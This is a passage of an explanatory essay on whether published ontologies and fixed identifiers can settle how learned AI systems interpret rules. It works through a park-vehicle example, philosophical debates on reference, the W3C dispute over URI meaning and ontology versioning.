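# Whether fixed ontologies can pin down the meaning of rules for learned AI systems

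## What would it take for an ontology to fix the meaning of a rule?

In computer science, an ontology is a published vocabulary of concepts. Each concept has a permanent identifier, such as a web address or numeric code, and formal statements relate the concepts to one another. Hospitals use ontologies for medical records and banks use them for financial transactions, mostly so that databases from different makers can exchange data. Researchers have also proposed ontologies as a language for the rules that AI systems should follow. Two systems given a rule in the same published terms might interpret it the same way, but it is not obvious that they will, because most AI systems now learn how to use words from training data rather than from definitions.

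The word "ontology" comes from philosophy, where it means the study of what exists. In *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, Gruber (1993) defined an ontology as "an explicit specification of a conceptualization", which is the definition computer scientists still quote. A conceptualization is the set of objects, concepts and relationships that someone assumes to exist in some area, simplified for some purpose. To specify it, the designer lists terms, explains each in ordinary language, and adds axioms, which are formal statements such as "every car is a vehicle". According to Gruber, axioms constrain the interpretation of the terms. Such constraints can still leave more than one interpretation open, so they don't necessarily fix what the terms mean.

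### A rule about a park

"No vehicles in the park" is a stock example in legal philosophy, and it keeps turning up in work on language models. *Speaking of Language* (2026), a review of research on how computers handle talk about language, uses it to ask about skateboards. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) asks about an ambulance. Suppose a city decides to write the rule in an ontology. It creates the identifier park:Vehicle (short for a full web address) and publishes three axioms:

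- Every park:Car is a park:Vehicle.
- Every park:Vehicle can carry people or goods.
- Nothing is both a park:Vehicle and a park:Animal.

The rule then becomes "for every x, if x is a park:Vehicle, x may not enter the park." Given that something is a car, any correct reasoning program will derive that it may not enter. Given that something is an animal, the program will derive that it is not a vehicle, so the rule does not cover horses even though they carry people.

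The skateboard is harder to classify. It can carry a person, but that doesn't settle whether it is a vehicle. The second axiom requires every vehicle to be able to carry something, but it also allows for things that can carry something and are not vehicles, such as stretchers and rucksacks. All three axioms are true whether or not the extension of park:Vehicle (the set of things to which the term applies) includes skateboards.

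The city could tighten the definition, as Gruber recommends. He prefers definitions that give both necessary and sufficient conditions wherever a designer can find them. "A vehicle is anything with wheels that can carry people or goods" covers skateboards, but it also covers prams and wheelchairs. The new terms can be unclear too, since somebody has to decide whether the rollers under a sledge are wheels. Gruber also advises designers to claim as little about the world as the job requires and to choose the weakest theory, "allowing the most models", where a model is any assignment of extensions that makes all the axioms true. He thinks the two recommendations are compatible because a designer should draw few distinctions and define tightly the ones that matter. A city that wanted one vocabulary for parks, ports and car insurance might well choose not to specify whether a skateboard is a vehicle.

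On Gruber's account, an agent commits to an ontology if its observable actions are consistent with the ontology's definitions. This commitment guarantees "consistency, but not completeness", so a gate robot that admits skateboards and another that turns them away can both satisfy it. The incompleteness is a defect when people want the vocabulary to determine what a rule prohibits, but not when the ontology is only meant to let programs exchange queries and data.

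### From the term to the thing at the gate

Axioms connect terms only to other terms, so a separate step, called grounding, is needed to connect park:Vehicle to an object approaching the gate.

A current system shows where the step falls. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, built a prototype called AgenticRei, which checks the actions of AI agents (language models that call software tools on their own) against rules with web identifiers. One of its rules prohibits reading protected health information. The rule engine applies that single prohibition to every type of record that a loaded ontology declares to be a subclass, such as treatment plans and genetic test results, and if someone adds a new subclass the rule covers it without an edit. The query itself takes less than a millisecond. All of this exactness begins, however,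 with a record that already carries the label "treatment plan". If a clerk has filed the plan as an ordinary memo, the prohibition on health information does not fire. (The prototype refuses whatever no rule permits, which may limit the damage but does not correct the label.)

The simplest way for a program to ground its terms is with a table. A gate program might have one in which "car", "lorry" and "motorcycle" point to park:Vehicle and "pram" does not. Anyone can read the table and predict what the program will do. If nobody has entered "skateboard", the program returns nothing or a default its programmer chose.

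A learned system is an AI system whose use of terms comes from training on data. The usual kind is a neural network, which consists of many numerical weights that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. The network contains no written entry defining "vehicle", but it will still classify the skateboard, a mobility scooter, and machines that did not exist when the city wrote its rule.

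Language models often apply rules sensibly. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) cites earlier replications of experiments on human rule-following, in which the models' applications of rules correlated very highly with people's. Experiments of this type use stories such as a ban on shoes in an apartment, meant to keep the floor clean, and include visitors who break the wording of the rule without defeating its purpose. *Speaking of Language* reports more mixed results in legal interpretation, where the leading models match human judgments to some degree but can still give an implausible answer to a yes-or-no question. In both cases, a learned system can acquire a working use of a word like "vehicle" without an ontology. The ontology would have to add some assurance that differently trained systems apply a rule the same way, because systems whose answers correlate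 highly with people's on average can still differ on exactly the cases people argue about.

### Four things two agents can share

When people say that two systems "use the same concept", they may mean that the systems share an identifier, a definition, an internal concept, or verdicts on cases. If the park's north and south gates each have their own system, the two systems can easily share some of these without sharing the others.

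Both gates write park:Vehicle in their logs, but the north gate runs on last year's copy of the ontology, which lacks the city's new axiom that every electric scooter is a vehicle. So the gates use the same identifier with different definitions. This is why Klein and Fensel, in *Ontology versioning on the Semantic Web*, want a separate identifier for each version of a changed definition.

Now the north gate updates its copy so that the axioms match. Both gates respect every axiom, but the north gate still stores the concept as rows in a table, while the south gate's neural network encodes it as a representation, a pattern of internal activity. The idea of an ontology allows this difference. Gruber (2009) states explicitly in *Ontology*, an encyclopedia entry, that an agent need not use the ontology's terms to encode its own knowledge. Two networks could also encode the concept differently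 and both classify every car correctly. One trained on street photographs might respond mainly to wheels and size, and another trained on insurance documents mainly to whether a thing needs a licence.

Suppose instead that the city installs identical copies of one network at both gates, so that both use the same internal concept of "vehicle". The gates can still reach different verdicts, because a verdict depends on the rule as well as the word. If an electric bicycle scores 0.6 for "vehicle", the north gate keeps it out because it bars anything above 0.5, while the south gate lets it in because it bars only scores above 0.8. If an ambulance scores 0.99, the north gate bars it, but the south gate lets it through because its instructions include the rule's purpose, which is to protect people on foot.

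Two people or systems can reach the same verdicts without sharing an ontology. A warden who has never heard of ontologies may turn away exactly the things that are turned away at the north gate. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) bases a method on this. The method shows two AI agents the same events, records whether each one assents to a term, dissents or stays neutral, and keeps only the terms on which they rarely contradict each other. It does not require the agents to have identical internal representations.

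For someone who has to enforce a rule, it is the verdicts that matter, but verdicts can be compared only on cases already tried. Two gates that give the same verdicts on a thousand cars, bicycles and prams may still give different verdicts on a delivery robot. Philosophers call the permanent possibility of such unsettled cases open texture. A shared definition or a shared internal concept matters because it gives some reason to expect the same verdicts on new cases too.

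For an ontology to fix the meaning of the park rule, sharing the identifier would have to ensure that systems reach the same verdicts, even on things nobody has yet tried to bring into the park. The axioms would have to settle those cases, and every system would have to use the same version of the axioms, ground the terms in the same way and apply the rule in the same way. An ontology supplies the identifier and the axioms, but the grounding comes from elsewhere.

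### Why people want fixed vocabularies for AI rules

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, observe that surprisingly little of the long-running research on machine-readable norms has reached AI alignment. Developers mostly fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected data, or write principles in ordinary language for it to follow. When the principles are in ordinary language, the model interprets its own rules, and its interpretation can vary from one occasion to the next. Joshi and colleagues call this "security reasoning drift", a term they take from the makers of a rival framework. To prevent it, they keep the rules in a separate engine. This also helps auditors, because each log entry records the rule that matched and a digital fingerprint of the whole rule base, which shows which version was in force. A company that replaces its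 language model twice a year can also leave the rule file untouched, which is useful if it has made commitments to a regulator.

Another motive is interoperability, the ability of different systems to work from the same data and rules. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes robots whose safety rules refer to a fixed list of tags, so that "flammable" and "heat source" each map to one tag. The rules stay the same when an engineer moves them to a different robot; only the part that names the robot's actions changes. In *An ontological approach to foster the convergence, interoperability and operationalization of frameworks* (2026), Pileggi links the AI ethics principles of Australia and the European Union, and declares "Fairness" in one equivalent to "Fairness" in the other. The declaration lets a single query search both, but it cannot show that Australian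 and EU officials would call the same system unfair. Pileggi also concedes that partial matches can introduce inaccuracies.

The most official attempt so far is IEEE 7007-2021, an ontological standard for "ethically driven" robots. IEEE (2021), the international engineering association, published it in November 2021 and lists it as active, with a companion standard on AI risks in development. In *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, working group members Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues (2023) list its five ontologies: one for general notions and one each for norms and ethical principles, data privacy, transparency, and ethical violations. They hope the standard will support audits, unambiguous communication and cooperation across borders. It contains no particular ethical norms, so whoever builds on it has to supply them.

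Their worked example is a robot that advises rescue teams during floods. It must send emergency services to areas at high risk of flooding, and it must not evacuate people into an unsafe area. In the formal version, an evacuation is automatically disabled if its destination has the property "unsafe". But the example's designers simply enter as a fact that a place called "wobegon" is at high risk. A working robot would have to infer this from rainfall, water levels and camera images, and two robots could do so differently while both using the standard's terms correctly.

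The definitions can also change. The standard uses a more expressive logic than OWL, the Web Ontology Language that many developers know, and the working group's OWL translation keeps the concepts and relationships but not all of the axioms. A robot built from the OWL version therefore uses the standard's terms with fewer constraints on their meaning. Houghtaling and colleagues also expect the concepts to change as technology and regulation do, and they warn that jurisdictions may interpret the privacy terms differently.

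### The hope and the doubt

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* that safety cannot emerge from inside a probabilistic system and "must be anchored in an independent, formal, and symbolic foundation". In their household robot, a language model drafts a plan and a logic program checks it against a safety ontology. The checker approves the plan, asks a question if it lacks a fact, or returns the reasoning that shows the plan is dangerous, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, so there will be sparks. The model then repairs the plan. On the team's home-safety tasks, this removed every hazardous action, and the robot still met 77.3 percent of its goal conditions, more than any system they compared it with. If the approach generalises, the meaning of "hazard" would be defined in the ontology, where people can inspect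 it, and the choice of planning model would matter much less. But the checker relies on a learned vision model to identify each object and its material, so if that model mistakes a metal pot for ceramic, the checker will not apply the axiom about metal.

A shared term may hide a disagreement as easily as prevent one. Schoenegger and colleagues imagine one agent telling another to flag "high-risk" cases. The first applies the term to any concern, the second only to severe ones, and the second misses real threats while "both agents believe they are enforcing the same policy". This can happen even when both agents come from the same maker, because further training, different instructions or a routine update can change how one of them applies a term while the label stays the same. Schoenegger and colleagues call this change semantic drift. Replacing the English phrase with a permanent identifier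 would not by itself make the agents agree on which cases to flag, and it could make the mismatch harder to find, since an auditor comparing their logs would see the same code in both.

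## How much do formal definitions settle, and who decides what an identifier names?

The park's ontology left the skateboard open, and logic offers a way to measure how much an ontology leaves open. Model-theoretic semantics, which goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski in the 1930s, explains the meaning of a formal language by the conditions that make its sentences true. An interpretation assigns each term an extension, which settles which objects fall under Car, Vehicle and so on. Adopting an axiom rules out the interpretations that make it false, and axioms constrain the meaning of the terms only to that extent. A theorem is a sentence that is true under every remaining interpretation, so a reasoning program can derive it without knowing which interpretation anyone has in mind.

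### Five objects and eight extensions

Suppose there are five objects in or near a park: a sedan, a bicycle, a skateboard, a tank displayed as a monument, and a pedestrian. The ontology has three terms (Car, Vehicle and Person) and two axioms: every car is a vehicle, and no person is a vehicle. Without the axioms, each term might or might not apply to each object, which gives 2¹⁵, or 32,768, interpretations. With the axioms, each object can only be a car and a vehicle, a vehicle but not a car, a person, or none of these. That leaves 4⁵, or 1,024, interpretations, so the two axioms rule out about 97 percent of the possibilities.

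If everyone agrees that Car applies only to the sedan and Person only to the pedestrian, then the sedan must be a vehicle and the pedestrian cannot be one. The axioms do not determine whether the bicycle, the skateboard or the tank is a vehicle. Eight extensions of Vehicle (2 × 2 × 2) therefore satisfy the axioms, ranging from the sedan alone to everything except the pedestrian.

Suppose the system at the north gate applies Vehicle to the sedan and the bicycle, while the one at the south gate applies it only to the sedan. Both readings satisfy the axioms and every theorem, because a theorem holds under all eight extensions by definition. "The bicycle is a vehicle" holds under four of the eight, so neither that sentence nor its denial is a theorem. The two gates would therefore treat a cyclist differently even though their axioms are the same.

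The city could add a fact about each of the three doubtful objects, which would leave one extension. But each new unlisted object would double the number of extensions, so twenty would allow more than a million. A general definition looks more promising. Suppose the city declares that a vehicle is anything that has wheels and is for transport. Once somebody fixes the extensions of "has wheels" and "is for transport", only one extension of Vehicle remains, so in that sense the definition works.

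As with the rollers under the sledge, the axioms don't fix the new terms either. One agent may hold that the tank has wheels (they run inside its tracks) and is for transport (it once carried a crew), while another denies one or both. All eight extensions of Vehicle are still possible. The number of interpretations of the whole vocabulary has risen from 8 to 192, because each thing that is not a vehicle can now fail the definition in three ways, by lacking wheels, by not being for transport, or both. Defining "wheel" and "transport" would introduce further terms with the same problem. Defining a term through others can still be worthwhile, since people may agree about wheels more readily than about vehicles, but that agreement comes from how they apply the word "wheel" to things, not from the definition.

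### What the designer had in mind

The city presumably had one of the eight extensions in mind, or a few of them. This gap between what a designer means and what the axioms allow is central to Guarino's account of what an ontology is in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems* (1998). He starts by observing that a term's meaning is more than its extension on a particular day. For toy blocks on a table, the meaning of "above" is whatever gives the right list of stacked pairs for each possible arrangement of the blocks, not just the current one. Guarino represents this meaning as a function from possible states of the world to extensions, and he calls a set of such functions a conceptualization.

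An interpretation is intended if it fits the conceptualization in some possible state of the world. An ontology is a set of axioms that a designer chooses so that the interpretations satisfying them come as close as possible to the intended ones. Guarino, Carrara and Giaretta had already described the aim in *Formalizing Ontological Commitments* (1994) as specifying intended meaning by constraining the possible interpretations.

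Guarino thinks an ontology can specify a conceptualization only indirectly. Finding the right axioms is difficult and sometimes inconvenient, so an ontology will usually admit some unintended interpretations. Even a list of exactly the intended ones would describe the conceptualization only weakly, because different states of the world can produce the same extensions. He writes that such a list "just excludes some absurd interpretations".

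He concludes that two systems with the same vocabulary are not guaranteed to agree unless they also share a conceptualization, and that they cannot agree if their intended interpretations do not overlap. He warns that two ontologies may overlap even when the intended interpretations behind them do not. The gates are an extreme case because their axioms are identical, so the same eight extensions satisfy both. But if the north gate's designer meant bicycles to count and the south gate's designer meant them not to, they have no intended interpretation in common, and comparing the files could not reveal this.

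A designer can narrow the gap by writing richer axioms or by describing more of the world. In the blocks example, Guarino adds the location of every block, which determines whether one block is on another. In principle, such additions could produce a "perfect" ontology, which allows exactly the intended interpretations. "Vehicle" has no obvious equivalent of these locations, since two people could know every physical fact about a skateboard and still disagree over whether it is a vehicle. Detailed ontologies are also hard to develop and slow to reason with. Guarino therefore expects working systems to use coarse ones. He says these are for users who "already agree on the underlying conceptualization", which is discouraging for people who want a shared vocabulary to produce that agreement.

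### Putnam's shuffle and Lewis's reply

One might still hope that enough axioms would eventually squeeze out every unintended interpretation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that no number of axioms could. His argument starts from the intended interpretation and shuffles the objects. In the park, it is enough to swap the sedan with the pedestrian wherever either occurs:

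| Term | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Car | sedan | pedestrian |
| Vehicle | sedan, bicycle | pedestrian, bicycle |
| Person | pedestrian | sedan |

After the swap, "every car is a vehicle" and "no person is a vehicle" are both still true. So is every other true sentence in the vocabulary, however long, because the swap changes which object plays which role but leaves the pattern of roles the same. Naming individual objects doesn't help, since the swap also changes what the names refer to. Adding more true axioms therefore can't rule out the swap, even though "no vehicle may enter the park" now keeps out the pedestrian and lets in the sedan.

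Halpin (2009) makes a similar point in the doctoral thesis *Sense and Reference on the Web*, using the kind of data people publish online. In the example, a statement uses the property "architect" to link an identifier for the Eiffel Tower to one for Gustave Eiffel. Formally, the statement is just as true if the first identifier denotes the man and the second the tower, or if they denote the numbers 1 and 2, provided that the extension of "architect" changes to match.

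Nobody believes that city officials mean pedestrians when they write "car". The natural explanation is that their dealings with cars connect the word to cars. Putnam answered that a theory of this connection is also made of sentences. A shuffle can change the extension of "connects" along with the rest, so the theory is also true under the shuffled interpretation.

The philosopher David Lewis replied in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that Putnam had mistaken a condition on interpretations for one more sentence to interpret. An interpretation that fails the condition is wrong, whether or not anyone has put the condition into words. Lewis's condition is that some extensions are more eligible to be meant than others, because their members really resemble one another. Electrons form a natural class, while the pedestrian and the bicycle without the sedan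 form a gerrymandered one. For Lewis, the correct interpretation is the one that best combines fit with what speakers say and eligibility of the extensions.

If Lewis is right, "car" does not mean pedestrian, and most of Putnam's other shuffles fail for the same reason. But his reply is less helpful for choosing among the eight extensions. A class with the sedan and the tank but no bicycle may look contrived, but "things that people ride or drive" and "things that need a number plate" both look reasonable, and they give different answers about the bicycle. Eligibility seems to exclude interpretations that no park warden would adopt and leave the ones that wardens argue about. It also depends on some classes being more natural than others for every observer, an idea that researchers studying natural latents are trying to express mathematically.

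### The dispute over who settles what a URI denotes

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to build the Semantic Web, a project for publishing data that programs can combine on their own. It names everything, including people, places and abstract concepts, with URIs (Uniform Resource Identifiers), such as web addresses. Its basic language is RDF, in which each statement has a subject, a property and an object. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets Web standards, was finishing the RDF specification in 2003 when a draft passage on "social meaning" started a dispute. Halpin recounts that the passage said publishing an RDF document carries the same responsibilities as making an assertion in any other format, and that the document's meaning goes beyond what logic can derive from it. One commenter, Bijan Parsia, called such language "dangerously underthought and underspecified".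 W3C's *SocialMeaning*, a wiki page on the dispute, lists six camps, from people who saw no problem to people who thought it could not be solved.

The main opponents were Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, and Pat Hayes, the AI researcher most responsible for RDF's formal semantics. On 30 June 2003, Berners-Lee proposed that each URI has a single meaning, that its owner's statements about it are authoritative, and that other people cannot change the meaning by consistently misusing the URI.

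Hayes (2003) answered on W3C's public mailing list that it was "simply untenable to claim that all names identify one thing". His counterexample came from W3C's own standards, in which one URI denotes the class of all classes of a certain kind, but the contents of that class vary between interpretations. He added that publishing a definitive ontology does not provide a unique meaning either.

Berners-Lee (2003) replied the same day that he was describing a design, not a natural language, and that people might follow it imperfectly. Under that design, anyone who uses a URI accepts its owner's definition as part of the contract. "We are not experimental philosophers," he wrote, "we are philosophical engineers." His example was the "From:" line in an email. Spammers filled it with whatever would pass the filters and maintained that it meant what they said it meant. The specification gave the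 line a particular meaning, and the courts upheld it.

In a long answer the next day, Hayes argued that the demand for unique identification was incoherent, not just unattainable. A sender can transmit only symbols, never an interpretation of them, so a receiver always has several interpretations to choose from. Arithmetic ought to be the best case for fixed meaning, and mathematicians before about 1930 would have said that addition had a unique meaning. Gödel's work made that hard to maintain, and Hayes saw no reason why a network of memory chips and optical fibre should fix meanings more firmly than mathematicians could. Complete precision would also be odd, he thought, because once people knew enough to single out what a name refers to, anything further they learned about it would have to be either redundant or inconsistent with what they knew. He pointed out that the courts, not the specification,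 had decided the matter of spam.

Hayes accepted part of Berners-Lee's proposal. He agreed that the users of a term should treat its owner's published document as shared information. He would also have welcomed a style guide encouraging people to use each URI for one thing, as long as nobody presented the advice as a law of the system.

By 24 July the two agreed on some points. Berners-Lee approvingly quoted Hayes's argument that agents can exchange inferences without knowing what their URIs denote. When a program merges statements from two agents, it treats each URI as one name, so any acceptable interpretation has to make both agents' statements true together. If the north gate publishes "the bicycle is a vehicle" and the park office publishes "no vehicle may enter", a program that merges them can conclude that the bicycle may not enter. This conclusion holds under every interpretation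 that satisfies both statements, so nobody has to identify the right one or even assume that only one is right. Berners-Lee replied that he could live with saying that a shared URI makes the agents "mean" the same thing but not that it "denotes" one.

Hayes's point may be enough for combining databases. Applying a rule at a gate takes more, because somebody has to classify the bicycle before the inference can begin, and merging statements will not do that. Merging can also combine two different uses of a term. If staff at the south gate have published "the bicycle is not a vehicle", the merged data will contain a contradiction, and an engineer can look for its cause. If they merely let bicycles through and publish nothing about them, the data will look consistent and nobody will notice that the term is being used in two ways.

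The argument resumed when Berners-Lee (2007) wrote that "Unlike a word, a URI has an owner" and that using it for anything but what the owner has chosen is an error. He compared standard vocabularies with standard pipe threads and railway gauges, which committees also had to settle. Hayes (2007) asked how an owner could tell anyone else what they had chosen: "How does one publish an intention?" Someone who wants a URI to denote the planet Venus or a pet cat can only describe the thing, and it is not clear how much description is enough. Hayes granted that W3C's experts had defined OWL's built-in terms about as well as anyone can define a vocabulary. But the OWL standard does not define the terms its users introduce. Users have to write ontologies for those, and a finite ontology cannot single out its referents.

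Berners-Lee's comparison with pipes shows the uses and limits of owning an identifier. A committee can publish the dimensions of a thread, and any plumber can measure a pipe to see whether it conforms, but there is no such gauge for "vehicle". Ownership does give somebody the right to rule when the gates disagree, which nobody has for words in ordinary English, and that is a substantial benefit for a city. But the owner can rule only on cases that come to its attention, and it has to express the ruling in more words.

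### Access, reference and use

Hayes and Halpin's *In Defense of Ambiguity* traces part of the quarrel to the word "identify", which people were using for two different relations, access and reference. A URI gives access to something if it provides a causal path to it, as when a browser sends a request to an address and receives a page. A URI refers to something if somebody uses it to mention that thing. Engineers control access, which ought to be unambiguous. Reference depends on how people use language, and the Web's technical design has no direct influence on it. Someone who enters the full address of park:Vehicle into a browser receives the city's document about vehicles, not the vehicles. Both gates can usefully retrieve the same document, but they still have to interpret it.

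Even people who communicate successfully may interpret a word differently for years. Hayes and Halpin describe two native English speakers who disagreed about whether a fitted carpet was "in" an office or "part of" it. Each was amazed that the other could believe something so obviously false. After more than an hour, they worked out that one of them thought of an office as roughly a place to inhabit, and the other as the volume enclosed by its walls. Presumably, none of their earlier conversations had depended on the difference.

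Hayes and Halpin argue that more precise ontologies do not necessarily help, because they introduce distinctions that people can draw in different ways. An ontology that only records that people have mailboxes and friends can treat "person" as a simple category. A more philosophical one has to settle whether a person is a thing that persists through time or a history with earlier and later parts. A program that confuses these views could conclude that Berners-Lee is both 52 years old and 7 years old. Similarly, on a small scale, the two new terms in the definition of Vehicle raised the number of interpretations from 8 to 192.

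In his thesis, Halpin describes three positions on what a URI means. The logicist position, which he attributes to Hayes, is that a URI refers to whatever satisfies the formal semantics. The direct reference position, which he attributes to Berners-Lee, is that it refers to whatever its owner intended. Halpin defends the third, a public language position he takes from Wittgenstein's later philosophy, which is that the meaning of a URI is its use by a community of agents. On the W3C wiki, Daniel Weitzner had similarly recommended declaring that the meaning of RDF data is its use on the Web and getting on with the work.

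Halpin had practical reasons for his choice. The logicist position leaves too much open for human users, who often cannot tell what kind of thing a URI refers to. Direct reference had not worked as its supporters hoped either. When Halpin looked for URIs matching search terms from the query log of Microsoft's search engine, he found that the same thing was still likely to have several URIs, which people had created separately instead of reusing one. His remedy was to use the results that users judge relevant to an ordinary web search as evidence about which URI suits the same words. Adding this evidence considerably improved a program's ability to find the right URIs.

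The public language position explains well why shared terms often work even though no definition fixes their meaning. It is less helpful when a community's use is divided or does not yet exist. If half the town calls a skateboard a vehicle, use does not settle how the gates should treat it, and for a machine invented last week there is no use to consult. Insurers, traffic police and park wardens may also use the same identifier differently, so someone has to decide whose use counts.

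### Can a shared history secure shared reference?

Externalist philosophers, above all Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s, held that what a word refers to depends largely on facts outside the speaker's head, such as the word's history. This idea is attractive for learned systems because two networks might encode "vehicle" quite differently and still refer to the same things, having both learned the word from the same community.

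Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, explain the view with a student called Luke. Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it falsely credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because a chain of earlier uses connects his word to Peano. This holds even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. In Kripke's simplified picture, somebody first attaches the name to the thing in a sort of baptism, and each later speaker picks up the name from an earlier one.

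Mandelkern and Linzen think the same may hold for language models. The strings of symbols in a model's training text have histories, which is their reply to critics who argue that reference cannot arise from strings alone. If Luke can refer to Peano after reading one sentence, a lack of direct experience should not prevent a model from doing so. What matters is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. Mandelkern and Linzen find the arguments that it doesn't unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that it does. They also accept that a model may belong to many communities at once because its training data are so diverse, which might leave much of its reference indeterminate. A model trained on traffic codes, insurance policies and toy catalogues, for example, has inherited several histories of the word "vehicle". Mandelkern and Linzen add that the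 same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale.

Some people at W3C wanted to apply Kripke's theory to URIs, treating the registration of a web address as the baptism. Hayes and Halpin object that an owner can only convey the referent to others by describing it, and descriptions are ambiguous. A name's referent can also change as the name passes from one speaker to another. They cite the philosopher Gareth Evans's example of "Madagascar", which Africans may have used for part of the mainland and which Marco Polo took to be the name of an island.

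Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think existing externalist theories describe human habits too closely, since an AI system neither points at things nor intends to follow earlier speakers. They look instead for something in the system's history that could serve as a baptism. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary system that rates loan applicants. It trains on old cases that a programmer has labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and a score measures how closely its answers match the labels. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this training attaches its output to the property of being high risk.

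Labelling errors and the choice of scoring method both make it harder to say what the system's output denotes. Suppose the programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers as high risk. The output might then denote high risk, which is what the programmer meant, or the property of being either high risk or one of those three people, which is what fits the labels. Scoring methods also differ in how they treat errors. The Brier score, a common method, penalises the square of the gap between the predicted probability and the truth, while log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If the system gives a high-risk applicant a 0.1 percent probability of being high risk instead of 1 percent, the Brier penalty rises by less than 2 percent and the log-loss penalty by 50 percent.

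Suppose also that SmartCredit makes its most extreme mistakes about bitcoin speculators. Cappelen and Dever describe two versions of their theory, one for each scoring method. One could imply that "high risk" in the system's output denotes high risk, and the other that it denotes being either a bitcoin speculator or some other kind of high-risk applicant. They choose between the versions by asking which would give the system's users more knowledge. The answer depends on how many speculators apply and whether the bank lends to them. If so, "high risk" could denote different properties at two banks that trained the same network on the same labels. Cappelen and Dever find it quite plausible that many such cases have no answer in advance and that speakers will have to decide them.

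Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both accounts. They point out that Kripke himself required a hearer who takes over a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. They argue that language models cannot have such an intention, even implicitly, because training teaches the models only to predict which fragments of text follow which. They also argue that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the model's initial encoding of the word. Later layers of the network take the surrounding words into account and produce different patterns for the two meanings, so this argument is weaker than the one about intention.

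The gates' owner may not need to settle this debate, because a gate can keep out bicycles whether or not its output means anything. The debate matters more for what people can say about a mistake. If both gates' outputs refer to vehicles, they contradict each other about the bicycle, and at least one may be wrong by the meaning of "vehicle". If the outputs mean nothing, or denote different properties, the gates only behave differently, and one of them has behaved in a way the city did not want.

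Even if externalism is right about language models, a model and a person can use a word to refer to the same things and still classify particular things differently. Putnam, as Mandelkern and Linzen report, imagined a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches. This person's word "beech" still refers to beeches, because the speaker relies on the experts, so calling an elm a beech is false. Externalism explains how people can refer to the same things despite great differences in what they know, so it has to allow for such differences in classification.

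An expert can correct this speaker because there is something to find out about the tree. The same is true of water, Putnam's best-known example. People used the word for centuries before anyone knew the chemical formula, and a chemist can now settle whether a clear liquid is water. A rule about water or mercury might therefore have a definite meaning that its users have not fully discovered, and better instruments would help them agree on how it applies. "Vehicle", "high risk" and "unfair" do not seem to be words of this kind. No laboratory test will show whether a skateboard is a vehicle. The nearest thing to an expert is whoever has the authority to decide, and a gate system that defers to the city will still have to guess if a skateboard arrives before the city has ruled on it.

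## What happened when ontologies changed while their identifiers stayed the same?

When the city rules on skateboards, someone will have to edit its ontology, but other people's records and rules will already contain park:Vehicle. Klein and Fensel analysed this kind of situation in 2001, when Semantic Web researchers expected programs to start combining data without human supervision. A person reading an old record can often tell from background knowledge that a word has changed its meaning, but these programs could not, and would apply whatever definition they found.

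Ontologies need editing when the world changes, as when a university merges two departments. They also need editing when people think about the same world differently, often because they have a new use for the ontology. Klein and Fensel imagine a map of Amsterdam's traffic connections that someone designed for cyclists and later adapts for boats. The bridges that take cyclists over canals are obstacles that delay boats. People also restate ontologies in another formal language. Klein and Fensel set this case aside because it should leave the meaning alone, but in practice a translation can lose axioms, as the OWL version of the IEEE robot standard did.

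### Old data and new definitions

An edit can cause trouble in two directions. Someone may use the new ontology to read data that people recorded under the old one, or use an old copy of the ontology to read new data. Klein and Fensel classify changes by which of these uses remain valid:

| Type of change | Old data, new ontology | New data, old ontology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully compatible | valid | valid | rewording a description |
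| Backward compatible | valid | not valid | adding an independent concept |
| Upward compatible | not valid | valid | removing an independent concept |
| Incompatible | not valid | not valid | moving a concept within the hierarchy |

The table assumes the worst case, in which the data use every concept in the ontology. Redefining canals does not affect a web page that mentions only bridges. A publisher can promise that a new version of an ontology is compatible with earlier versions, because they already exist, but nobody can promise compatibility with future ones.

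The main example is a small ontology of Dutch higher education. In the first version, a University is a higher-education institution that provides academic education. The second version adds a separate concept, HBO, for institutions that provide professional education. In 2000 the Dutch government decided that both kinds of institution could call themselves universities, so the third version defines a University as an institution that provides academic or professional education.

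Klein and Fensel then ask what a program can conclude from old web pages under each of four ways of publishing the change. In the simplest, the publisher replaces the file and tells nobody. This does no harm when the only change is the addition of HBO, since "University" on an old page still means what it did. After the widening of 2000, the program loses information. An old page labelled "University" used to imply academic education, but the program can now correctly conclude only that the institution provides one kind of education or the other. Reading new pages with an old copy of the ontology is worse, because the program will falsely infer that a professional college labelled "University" provides academic education. Old data can also be false under a new definition if the change narrows the term.

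If the publisher announces the change but removes the old version, the program may be worse off than with no announcement. Any definition might have changed, so the program cannot rely on "University" even when the only change was the addition of HBO. Keeping both versions online solves this. The program can compare them, detect that the definition of University has changed, and rely only on what both versions state, that a University is a higher-education institution. If the definitions are precise enough, a reasoning program can also infer that the old University and HBO are both kinds of new University. The most careful publishers state that relation explicitly so that nobody has to infer it.

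Changing a definition without changing its identifier is more serious for rules than for search results. Suppose a ministry's rule allowed every University to award doctorates. If the ontology's editor widened the definition of University to include professional colleges, those colleges would gain the right to award doctorates, although nobody had changed the rule. AgenticRei's ban on reading health information is designed to expand in this way, which is convenient if the editor had the ban in mind but otherwise extends it by accident.

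### Keep the identifier or make a new one?

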